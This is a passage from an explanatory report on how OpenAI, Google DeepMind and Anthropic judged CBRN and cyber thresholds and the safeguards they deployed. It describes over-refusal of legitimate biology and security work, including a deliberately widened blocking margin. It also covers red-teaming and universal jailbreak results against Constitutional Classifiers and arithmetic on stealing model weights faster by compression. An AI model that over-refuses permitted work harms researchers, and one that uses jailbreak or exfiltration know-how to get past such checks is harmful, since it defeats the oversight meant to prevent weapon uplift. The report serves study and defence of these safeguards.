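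OpenAI also had seven biosecurity specialists spend three to five hours each with a version trained not to refuse. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could substantially help people who already had laboratory experience, such as graduate students, but it still made mistakes that could set back a semi-experienced attacker by months and cost thousands of dollars. The specialists were more concerned about a persistent, resourceful novice.

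A separate study tested novices, who were contractors with backgrounds in technical subjects other than biology. They took two one-hour quizzes on making abrin, a plant poison, or anthrax, one with ChatGPT agent and the other with search engines and other ordinary resources. The average abrin score was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it, and the average anthrax score was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without it.

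OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, 0.6 of a standard deviation. It tested whether the effect was larger than that and got p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. Testing whether the effect was smaller instead gives p-values of about 0.05 and 0.01. The data are therefore evidence against a large effect, especially for anthrax. They are compatible with a modest effect for abrin, where the averages differ by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

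The quiz is also weak evidence of whether the model met the High threshold, because participants used the product with its safeguards. If they gained nothing, the model might have lacked the knowledge, or the safeguards might have blocked it. OpenAI therefore used the result as evidence that the safeguards worked. To learn whether the model belonged in High, OpenAI would have needed to test novices using the unrestricted version, ideally in a laboratory, and it reported no such trial. It had expert opinion on how much novices might benefit, and scores that had gradually risen.

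OpenAI also had to consider whether to classify the model as Critical, which under its framework would have meant halting development. Specialists from the consultancy Signature Science used the model with its safeguards off to try to design new biological threats. They found that it was good at summarising published work but did not significantly help them design novel, workable threats, and they rated none of the conversations as Critical.

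### GPT-5 and the move into cybersecurity

OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary classification in biology when it released the model in August 2025. It had rated ChatGPT agent below High in cybersecurity, based on fairly clear evidence. The agent did about as well as o3 on more than 100 hacking puzzles. OpenAI also asked it to break into two simulated networks, one modelled on a small online shop. No model tested could complete either attack unaided or with only a rough plan, but all could when OpenAI supplied part of the solution as code.

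On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, its first launch treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. The reasons for precaution are somewhat different in cybersecurity than in biology. A simulated network can run the same software as a real one, so a test can include the whole attack, whereas a written biology test omits the laboratory work. Much of the uncertainty in cybersecurity is about whether the simulation is realistic, for example whether anyone is defending the network. A High classification in cybersecurity also triggers OpenAI's rules for large-scale internal use.

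### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google DeepMind uses two thresholds, while OpenAI uses one. The version of Google DeepMind's framework in force in 2025 provided for "early warning evaluations", with an alert threshold set below each critical capability level (CCL).

Google DeepMind's first alert came in cybersecurity, with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The public could not follow the decision closely at the time. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the company still had not published a model card, a week after a spokesperson had called one "forthcoming". Google DeepMind later confirmed that the model had reached the cyber alert threshold, but did not say which of its several versions reached it first.

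Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that pursues several lines of reasoning at once, also met the cyber alert threshold. On a set of hacking exercises, it solved 73 of 76 easy tasks, all 13 medium ones and 3 of 13 hard ones. These exercises could not rule out the CCL for helping human attackers, because they left out phases of an attack in which a person might benefit from the model. Google DeepMind therefore also used a benchmark of individual skills. Deep Think solved 4 of its 12 hard challenges, and Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the CCL.

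Google DeepMind could not reach the same conclusion for CBRN weapons. Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had reached the alert threshold, and that the company needed more study to decide whether the model had also reached the critical capability level (CCL). The section on safeguards said the company "cannot rule out" that it had.

Written tests were only part of the evidence. Deep Think scored higher than earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice benchmark, and its answers to open questions were more detailed and sometimes more accurate. But it did not consistently or completely get through all the bottlenecks, the difficult steps an attacker must complete. Google DeepMind had described Gemini 2.5 Pro in almost the same words, as quoted in the AI Agent Index, an online catalogue of AI agents hosted by MIT, and had concluded that 2.5 Pro was below the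 CCL.

The main new evidence came from eight internal and seven external experts who worked through attack scenarios with Deep Think. They then estimated how much the model would raise a poorly resourced attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They judged that it gave "substantial uplift" over web searches in some parts of the process. Google DeepMind did not publish the estimates, and it withheld details of the scenarios to prevent misuse. It acknowledged that the experts disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, which makes any estimate of the increase uncertain.

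In response to the finding, Google DeepMind added filters, monitoring of use with human review, and penalties for abusive accounts. It argued in an internal safety case that these measures dealt with the risks it had found, and its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the case before launch. The company's security against theft already met the level that its framework then required for the CCL. In cybersecurity, where the company had an alert but had ruled out the CCL, it deployed safeguards and tested more often.

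The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Deep Think had "crossed a critical threshold in some risk areas" and that it might have reached the CBRN alert threshold. This reverses the two levels. Google DeepMind was sure that the model had reached the alert threshold but unsure whether it had reached the critical one. The company discussed both thresholds in the same paragraph, which may explain the mistake.

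### From Gemini 3 to Gemini 3.7

Google DeepMind answered its open question about Deep Think within four months. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025), it wrote that subsequent analysis had confirmed that Deep Think did not meet the CCL, but it did not specify the evidence. The same report defines "cannot rule out being at the CCL" as a formal designation. Google DeepMind applies it when the evidence does not exclude the CCL after allowing for uncertainty in the tests and threat models, and then puts safeguards in place accordingly.

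Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold for CBRN, although it scored significantly higher than Deep Think on a benchmark of practical biology. This is partly because Google DeepMind had changed the definition of the CCL. For Deep Think, the CCL concerned significant help with scientific protocols that substantially increased a low-resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Version 3 of the framework, which Google DeepMind (2025) published in September, led to a definition based on additional expected harm "at severe scale". The company considers the new definition better matched to real-world harm, and it may be, but the change means the two models' results are not directly comparable.

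The evidence had also changed. Expert testers found that Gemini 3 Pro gave poorly resourced attackers minimal help beyond what they could find on the web, mostly by saving time. Google DeepMind also considered early results from a randomised laboratory trial in which novices used several AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. It kept safeguards in place as a precaution, so Gemini 3 Pro had some of the protections that the alert had prompted for Deep Think, even though it was below the alert threshold.

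In cybersecurity, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in Google DeepMind's skills test, compared with 6 for Gemini 2.5 models. That score alone would have been weak evidence that the model was below the CCL. But the company had expected the test to become too easy and had commissioned 13 harder challenges that simulate complete attacks. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish, so Google DeepMind again declared that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the CCL.

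| Model | Card or report | CBRN alert threshold | CBRN CCL | Cyber alert threshold | Cyber CCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Reached | Not ruled out at launch; later judged not met | Reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Not reached | Not reached | Reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Not reached | Not reached | Reached | Not reached |
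| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | Not stated | Judged unlikely | Not stated | Not reached |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Reached | Ruled out "with reasonable confidence" | Reached | Not reached |

Google DeepMind did not declare that any of these models had reached a CCL. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the alerts as a "safety buffer". If a frontier model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the CCL. Its description of the CBRN results still became more worrying. It called Gemini 3 Pro's information accurate and "occasionally actionable", and Gemini 3.1 Pro's "highly accurate and actionable", though still incomplete at critical stages.

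For the next model in the table, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) relied mainly on the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The company saw no material improvement over that model in the framework's risk areas and ran additional tests only in cybersecurity. About three weeks later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reported that a successor built on 3.6 Flash had reached the CBRN alert threshold. The successor was better at biology, scoring 82.1% against 76.1% on a set of research tasks, so its own gains may have brought it to the threshold. But 3.6 Flash could also have been close to the threshold already, and comparing it with an older model was not a good way to find out.

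The finding on Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most serious since Deep Think. Some experts obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both attack scenarios they tested. Google DeepMind still ruled out that the model had reached the CCL, because the average scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details. The need for steering is a fair reason if the concern is people who would not know how to do it, but it is less reassuring if they can copy the approach from someone who does.

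Google DeepMind also ruled out the tracked level for CBRN, which covers significant but not severe harm. It wrote that the model lacked the depth needed to complete "priority harm journeys", although some experts had completed both scenarios in the tests for the CCL. The two findings are consistent if the tests used different scenarios, but the card does not specify whether they did.

### Three forms of words

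Anthropic's "cannot rule out" implies a minimum probability that a model is over a threshold, while OpenAI's "no definitive evidence" implies a maximum. Suppose a developer would clear a model if it put that probability below 5%, and would call the danger proven above 95%. "Cannot rule out" would then be true of any model at 5% or higher, and "no definitive evidence" of any model at 95% or lower. A developer could honestly use either phrase for a model at 30%.

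OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High because a series of models was approaching the threshold. The phrase "no definitive evidence" is not in itself a reason for caution, since it applies equally to a spelling checker. It also leaves the strength of the evidence unclear, because a developer with a good deal of worrying evidence could still say that none of it was definitive. By contrast, Google DeepMind's "alert threshold reached" means that tests or expert review produced a positive finding, but it leaves open whether the model has reached the CCL.

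A hypothetical test result shows how the decisions could differ. Experts ask a new model for help with the ten hardest steps in making a known pathogen. It gives correct and usable answers on six, one more than the developer's previous model. Nobody has tested whether a novice could get the same answers or follow them in a laboratory.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy would have required the company to show that this model was far enough below the threshold, with an allowance for later improvements. Six steps out of ten and no laboratory evidence would hardly have been enough, so the ASL-3 safeguards would have been compulsory. OpenAI could correctly say that it had no definitive evidence, and its leaders would have to use their judgement. If they regarded the previous model as on the cusp, they would follow the precedent of ChatGPT agent and classify this one as High. If they did not, they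 could release it without the High safeguards and still correctly say that they had no definitive evidence.

Google DeepMind's decision would depend first on where it had set the alert. There would be no alert if the threshold were seven steps, but if it were five, experts would have to decide whether they could rule out the CCL. They might leave the question open and require a safety case, as with Deep Think, or rule out the CCL because the model needed expert questioning, as with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The users would probably get some safeguards either way, since Google DeepMind has kept safeguards on models below its thresholds.

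If the new model had managed only two steps, like its predecessor, all three companies would probably release it under lighter protections, and OpenAI's sentence about definitive evidence would still be true. But if novices had completed all ten steps in a laboratory with the model's help and failed without it, none of the three phrases would be adequate, and each company would have to acknowledge that the model was over its threshold.

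The phrase "cannot rule out" can also have different consequences at different companies, so readers need to know a developer's rule as well as its finding. When OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, it tightened security but did not yet classify the model at that level. Since at least November 2025, Google DeepMind has used "cannot rule out" as a designation that comes with safeguards.

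Even then, the public may not be able to check how the finding led to the decision. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a June 2026 comparison of eight documents from four developers, notes that the evidence most critical to a decision can remain inside the company. The experts' estimates for Deep Think are an example. OpenAI published more of its scores for ChatGPT agent but did not say what result would have kept the model below High.

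### Praise and scepticism

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, welcomed OpenAI's decision. In a commentary for the organisation, *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Nikki Teran particularly praised OpenAI for classifying the model as High without definitive evidence of risk. She thought other developers should take similar precautions, and also praised the detailed system card and the use of outside testers.

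Teran left open how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers who wanted fewer restrictions, and how it would balance their needs against security. She thought the most critical question might be how quickly the company could detect and stop someone trying to misuse the model. These questions all concern what happens after the classification. She did not examine whether the test results supported the classification itself, and an organisation concerned with biological weapons has good reason to prefer a false alarm to a missed danger.

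Companies have a publicity incentive to issue such warnings, since calling a model potentially dangerous also tells customers and investors that it is powerful. Published documents cannot settle what motivated a company, but some details fit badly with the less charitable view that the warnings are publicity. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent was no better than earlier models on several tests, and that novices using the protected product gained little or nothing. Google DeepMind put its finding on Deep Think in a model card and later withdrew the suggestion that the model might be over the CCL. Both companies also accepted filters that sometimes block harmless questions, which makes their products less useful and would not have been necessary for publicity.

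More evidence supports the objection that the classifications overstated the risk. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices using the leading models of mid-2025 completed the core tasks no more often than novices with only the internet. OpenAI's experts found errors that could delay an attacker by months, and Google DeepMind eventually decided that Deep Think had not reached the CCL. These results make it fairly likely that the models of summer 2025 gave most novices little practical help with a biological weapon.

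The laboratory results do not show that the precautions were a mistake. Neither company had them when it decided, and the trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. Both companies had also said that the danger was unproven. Some readers took the announcements to mean that the models had been proven to help people make weapons. The results are a stronger argument against that claim than against protecting the models while the question was open.

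## What the extra protections do and how well they hold

The higher tiers add two sets of protections. The first stands between users and the model and is meant to stop anyone from getting sustained help with a weapon. The second guards the model weights against theft.

### The path of a request

When someone asks Claude Opus 4 how to grow a dangerous virus, a classifier checks the question first and can block it. The classifier is a separate language model that Anthropic has trained to tell harmful text from harmless text. If it doesn't block the question, Opus 4 may still refuse, because Anthropic trains its models to turn down such requests. If Opus 4 begins to answer, a second classifier checks the reply as it is generated and can stop it partway.

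Anthropic also runs offline monitors over past conversations, within the limits of its privacy and retention rules. These monitors can use more time and computing power than a real-time filter, so they perform better, but the user may already have the reply by the time they run. They help Anthropic find jailbreaks that got past the classifiers and count the harmless requests that the classifiers blocked by mistake.

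A developer can then act against the account. OpenAI combines automated scans with review by experts on biological threats. It bans users who try to make a weapon, tries to stop them from returning under other accounts, and may report extreme cases to the police. To test the process, OpenAI ran two days of its red-teamers' conversations through it, and staff banned every active tester. This was an easy case because the testers were there to ask for dangerous material, whereas a patient attacker would ask less often and use several accounts.

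Anthropic exempts vetted organisations from certain classifier blocks if their legitimate work requires it. Staff first check that the organisation is genuine, has basic security and has kept to the usage policy. They then monitor it and can switch the classifiers back on. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, it was building a similar programme for biodefence and the life sciences. Approved users would get detailed answers about research with both peaceful and harmful uses, but no help with weapons.

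### From a written list to a classifier

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers because each starts from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden uses in ordinary language. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. Its sample list for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping someone purify restricted chemicals. For Opus 4, Anthropic used three groups: prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that may be legitimate but are also relevant to a weapon.

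A language model without refusal training writes questions covering the whole list, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other programs translate these examples, paraphrase them, or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model also generates new attacks. The researchers add ordinary harmless questions and train the classifiers on all of these examples.

With synthetic examples, the company doesn't have to collect real conversations with would-be attackers, which are presumably rare. Staff can also extend the filter easily by editing the list and generating new examples. But a classifier learns only the dangers that somebody put on the list. The classifiers that Anthropic launched with Opus 4 covered only biological weapons, although the CBRN-3 threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

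The output classifier has to assess a reply before it is complete. Sharma and colleagues trained it to estimate, after each token (a word or part of a word), the probability that the whole reply will be harmful. The system stops the reply at the first token where this estimate passes a set threshold. A lower threshold stops more attacks, but also more harmless conversations.

### Why the target is a long conversation

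These classifiers are not meant to block every dangerous fact, so a user may still be able to get the chemical formula of a nerve agent, which is commonly available. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon. The main worry is therefore a universal jailbreak, which would work on nearly all of that person's questions. Sharma and colleagues add that novices cannot check the answers they get, so they need ones that are both detailed and reliably correct.

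They illustrate the point with a simple model, in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a project. If the project needs ten detailed answers, and the chances are independent, the attacker gets all ten with a probability of

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about one in 165. A universal jailbreak that worked 95% of the time would raise this to about 60%. If the project needed only three answers, however, even the weaker attacker would get them all 22% of the time. The model also flatters the safeguards, because a real attacker could ask again or find the missing step elsewhere.

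Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker if a little guidance is enough, for example if someone could get a good plan in one sitting and carry it out alone. It considers this less likely than a project that depends on repeated advice. This assumption matters because it also supports Anthropic's reading of its own standard. The ASL-3 text requires safeguards that are "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. Anthropic takes this to mean that it must identify the most likely routes to harm and put "significant obstacles" in them. It argues, correctly, that nobody has the statistics to set a numerical target, but its reading requires noticeably less than the word "robust" suggests.

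### OpenAI's layers for biology

For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI also expects a dangerous user to need weeks or months of persistent questioning, and it concentrates its safeguards on universal jailbreaks. It prepared for attacks by novices, the group used to define its High threshold, and by experts working with known biological threats.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with weapons and to give only general answers on sensitive biology. A fast classifier passes any content about biology to a slower reasoning model, which determines whether the user may see it. Both stages cover all the agent's traffic, including calls to outside tools.

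The fast classifier caught 96% of biology-related content in a test resembling normal traffic. The reasoning model caught 83.8% of the dangerous examples in a deliberately difficult set. If both rates applied to the same material, the two stages together would catch about 80%. The agent itself gave safe answers to 87.9% of hard prompts written by red-teamers with relevant doctorates. If the failures were unrelated, the share of such prompts that got past everything would be

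(1 − 0.879) × (1 − 0.80) ≈ 0.024

or about 2.4%. This figure is only illustrative because the three tests used different material. The real share could be higher, since a question that misleads the agent may well mislead the monitor too. It could also be lower, because OpenAI chose many of the monitor's examples precisely because an earlier version had missed them.

### The first measurements

The two best-known results for Constitutional Classifiers come from different systems and are easy to conflate. Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that refused nearly half of ordinary traffic, and thousands of hours of attack produced no universal jailbreak. Their later system added very few refusals.

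| | Prototype | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | CBRN weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Test | 183 active red-teamers, for an estimated 4,720 hours | About 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts |
| Result | No report answered all ten target questions at half the detail of an unguarded model | Attack success fell from 86% to 4.4% |
| Refusals | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
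| Added computing cost | Too high for practical use | 23.7% |

The improved system's result is still impressive, because refusal training alone had stopped only 14% of the same attacks. But machine-generated attacks don't adapt to a particular defence as human attackers do. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the full range of CBRN weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74% of traffic, more than four times the figure for chemistry.

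In February 2025, members of the public tried to jailbreak Anthropic's system in a public demonstration. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants got past at least the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. Its later safeguards report estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average.

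Anthropic also argues that successful jailbreaks tend to make the model less useful. It graded answers by how many important details they contained, and says an unguarded model scored consistently much higher. The unguarded model scored higher on seven of the eight questions, but on the eighth the jailbroken answers averaged 4.8 points against the unguarded model's 4.4. Anthropic notes that participants usually moved on once they had a passing answer, so the scores don't show how much detail they could have got.

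Before launching Opus 4, Anthropic tested the classifiers it planned to use. They blocked 99.7% of 10,000 attempts based on known jailbreaks. They also blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks that had extracted substantial detail from an early system, while the classifiers that had withstood the long red-teaming campaign blocked 93.1%. These results suggest that Anthropic had reduced refusals without losing much protection. They are less informative about new attacks, and Anthropic warned that the production classifiers were smaller than those in the public demonstration and might be easier to defeat.

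### The 2026 successor

A system that reads questions and answers separately can miss a reply that is dangerous only given the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) therefore replaced the two filters with an "exchange classifier" that reads the reply together with the question. This worked better but used 50% more compute, so they put a filter that uses less compute in front of it.

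In the final version, the cheap filter is a linear probe. As a model writes, it produces large sets of internal numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. This takes very little computation because the model has already produced the activations. If the score is high enough, the system sends the conversation to the full classifier and combines the two scores:

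final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Cunningham and colleagues ran this version alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5's live service in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version adds roughly 1% to the computation for a model like Opus 4, compared with 23.7% in the first study.

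The researchers also paid people to attack each version. They counted a weakness as high-risk if exploiting it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative cost of classifiers | High-risk weaknesses found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
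| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The system in the first row is probably close to the one Anthropic launched with Opus 4, since a bug bounty before that launch also used the ASL-3 classifiers to guard Claude Sonnet 3.7. Four of the 13 weaknesses in that row got the model to answer all eight questions, and those four took an average of 27 hours to find. If the two systems were the same, a skilled attacker could get past Anthropic's first ASL-3 classifiers in less than a working week.

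The reduction in cost is clear, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk weaknesses on average. If finds are independent, the chance of finding one or none would still be about 12%. The final system is probably stronger than the first, but one weakness is too little data to show by how much.

The 87% drop in refusals that Anthropic claims for the final system is measured from the 0.38% in the 2025 study. The drop is about 32% when measured from the 0.073% in the table. The final system also refuses slightly more traffic than the two versions before it.

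Anthropic says that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Cunningham and colleagues define one as an attack that works on a majority of the target questions, and the single weakness they found worked on at least six of eight, which would seem to meet that definition. Their results support the narrower claim that no attack drew answers to all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model.

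The paper also reported no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, but a footnote added that experts outside the bounty programme had found some, using automated tools and substantial effort. Testers found none in 1,736 hours on the final system, which is encouraging, but better-equipped attackers might well succeed.

### What government and other outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's biological safeguards before the launch of ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI, the institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing and repair, and all seven also worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI says it patched them and would give the institute the updated system for more tests. The institute had access to internal policy text and the monitor's reasoning, which made its task easier than an outside attacker's. The US Center for AI Standards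 and Innovation also had early access, but OpenAI's system card gives no separate result for it.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three partial weaknesses, each of which bypassed only some of the safeguard layers. It judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. But it warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, so one failure there could undermine the rest.

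OpenAI's 16 red-teamers with relevant doctorates submitted 179 sets of conversations, of which 16 exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. For each of the 16 sets, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that the content was allowed. It does not say how many fell into each group, so at most 16 of the submissions showed dangerous failures.

### What quick repairs can guarantee

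Both companies expected people to find more weaknesses after release, so their case for safety depends on repairing them quickly. They look for jailbreaks in their own traffic and on public forums, and pay researchers to report them. Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal CBRN jailbreak. It calculated that the top reward would pay $520 an hour for 50 hours of work. At the lowest reward, the same work would pay $30 an hour. Anthropic also promised to watch for signs that jailbreaks were worth more on the black market.

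Once Anthropic knows of an attack, a language model writes many variations on it and the company retrains the classifier on them. In an experiment with about 16,000 red-teaming prompts, Anthropic trained on variations of the earlier half and tested on the later half, and the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Both halves came from the same campaign, so many of the later attacks probably resembled the earlier ones. Anthropic says the method also helps against unfamiliar attacks, but less. Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it one or two hours, although deploying it could take days.

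Retraining cannot repair every failure. During the prototype's bug bounty, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged a reply. This error made one report look like a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expects some sophisticated attacks to require entirely new defences, which could take weeks or months.

Anthropic estimated that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or at most 9 to 18 days of a 90-day weapons project. The days without one would disrupt someone who needed advice after each failed experiment, which is the case Anthropic considers most likely. They would matter less to someone who saved up questions and asked them all while a jailbreak worked. The estimate leaves out jailbreaks that attackers keep secret, and fixing a jailbreak doesn't remove answers that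 users have already saved.

Some jailbreaks need a more urgent response than others. In 2026, Anthropic proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for rating the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity. The score depends on how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how hard it is to use, and how easily attackers can find it. Assessors may raise the score but not lower it. The scale is a draft and does not cover biology, but it would give companies and governments a way to distinguish a jailbreak that reveals one fact from one that gets answers across a whole field.

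### The cost to biologists and other users

Average refusal rates hide most of the burden on legitimate users. Suppose a service refuses 500 of a million requests, or 0.05%. If 2,000 of the million requests concern advanced biology and the service refuses 400 of those, biologists have one question in five refused, while almost nobody else notices the filter.

Published results suggest that refusals do concentrate in this way. In Anthropic's repair experiment, retraining raised the false positive rate on graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more on chemistry questions than on general traffic. Cunningham and colleagues report that their probe, used on its own, flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers they compared it with. Anthropic thinks it can reduce such errors by training on more examples of advanced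 but harmless biology.

OpenAI's rules deliberately deny ordinary users detailed help with designing, modifying or growing a self-replicating biological agent, even though vaccine research may require it. Its red-teamers flagged 25 cases in which the AI agent seemed needlessly cautious, and the company says it prefers to err in that direction.

Anthropic has said the same about cybersecurity. For Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, it widened what it calls the "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block to catch more of the harmful ones. Security professionals can't use the model for some everyday defensive work, or for the riskier tasks that Anthropic intends to block until it can better identify trustworthy users.

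Exemptions are a remedy for only some users. Anthropic offers them to organisations with which it has an established relationship, so a university or drug company probably has a much better chance of getting one than a student or a small laboratory. Each exemption also creates a new route for attackers, who could steal the exempt customer's access key. Anthropic monitors exempt customers and looks for leaked keys, which reduces this risk but makes each of these customers more expensive to serve.

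These drawbacks are small for most users, and the successor system has reduced them. The filters are harder to justify for the relatively few biologists who often trigger them, especially if the model turns out to be below the threshold. Developers could make it easier to judge whether the filters are justified for this group by publishing separate refusal rates for scientists and how long it takes to get an exemption.

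### Guarding the weights

None of these filters works on a stolen copy of the model. For Opus 4, Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls, many of which other security-conscious companies also use. Company computers run only approved software, sensitive code changes need extra review, and decoy systems help expose intruders. An employee who needs the model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires after a limited time. An attacker who takes over one account therefore does not automatically get the weights.

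The more unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each takes up two bytes, so that the whole file is 2,000 gigabytes. Over a connection that carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, a thief could copy it in

2,000 / 1.25 = 1,600 seconds

or about 27 minutes. If the company capped outgoing data at a thousandth of that speed, copying would take 18.5 days. A security team that noticed and stopped the traffic after three days would have lost about 16% of the file, and a model with most of its weights missing is unlikely to be of much use.

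The thief could shorten the copying time by compressing the weights. At half a byte each, the copy would take 4.6 days, and using three connections at the capped speed would cut that to about a day and a half. The company also has to send answers to its customers, and a service that produces a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends more than three times as much data as the cap in this example would allow. The limit therefore needs monitoring that can distinguish answers from stolen weights. Anthropic called its own limits preliminary and hoped eventually to lower them enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. It also said the weights might one day have to move to networks with no outside connection.

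The ASL-3 security standard is meant to protect against most criminals, political hackers and untargeted state attacks, but not against states that single out Anthropic or insiders who can get access to the weights. Some controls should still slow these attackers, since even an insider needs a second person's approval and the limit on outgoing data also applies to state hackers. But Anthropic did not claim that these controls would stop them, and the published description does not show how long the controls would withstand an attack.

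## Releasing a model to some users only, or with some abilities withheld

Anthropic was willing to sell Claude Opus 4 to anyone once ASL-3's filters and security controls were in place. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each built models whose hacking abilities they would not offer to everyone, even with similar safeguards. They gave the full models only to selected organisations, or sold the public a version without the most dangerous functions.

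### Between full release and none

Under vetted access, a developer checks who a customer is and what they will use the model for before giving them access. In a staged expansion, the developer starts with a small group and adds users as it learns how the model behaves. The developer can also run one model under two sets of safeguards, strict for the public and lighter for vetted users, or withhold specific abilities, such as writing working attack code. In practice, most limited releases combine several of these methods.

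| Option | Risk it reduces | Risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | Misuse by strangers | A dishonest employee or a stolen account at an approved customer |
| Staged expansion | Faults that show up only in real use, while few people can exploit them | Rare attackers, who may not appear until the last stage |
| One model, two sets of safeguards | Misuse by the public, without denying defenders the full model | A jailbreak that gives a public user the restricted abilities |
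| Withheld functions | The most harmful uses | Harmful projects that a user can assemble from permitted requests |

None of these options prevents harm that a model does while its developer is still training and testing it.

### Why cybersecurity led developers to partial release

Someone who wants to fix a program's flaws and someone who wants to use them to break in can send a model the same request. Anthropic's first classifiers could block a narrow area of biology that few customers needed, but a filter that blocks the search for software flaws also blocks the daily work of security professionals.

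Developers also can't easily leave hacking ability out of a model. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train that model on security tasks, and its hacking skill came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. Training a model to program very well therefore tends to make it good at hacking too. By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity.

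If defenders find a flaw before attackers do, they can publish a repair that protects everyone who installs it. A few weeks of exclusive access can therefore provide lasting protection, but only if the defenders use the time and their users install the repairs.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. The company said the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human researchers (Quartz, 2026). It gave access to members of *Project Glasswing*, its initiative to give the defenders of critical software a head start. Members included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations.

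Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. It also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling commercially. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) called the restriction "an unusual move".

Before its next release in June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, bringing the total to roughly 200. The head start over the general public lasted nine weeks. A strong model can find many flaws in that time, but volunteers who maintain open-source software may need longer to fix them all.

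### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model, two sets of safeguards

On 9 June, Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had strict safeguards. Only Glasswing members could use Claude Mythos 5, which had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to offer this level of ability to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough, and it now judged that they were.

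When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. The same happens with suspected distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's answers to train its own. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions had no such switch. Most biology requests, however, went to Opus 4.8.

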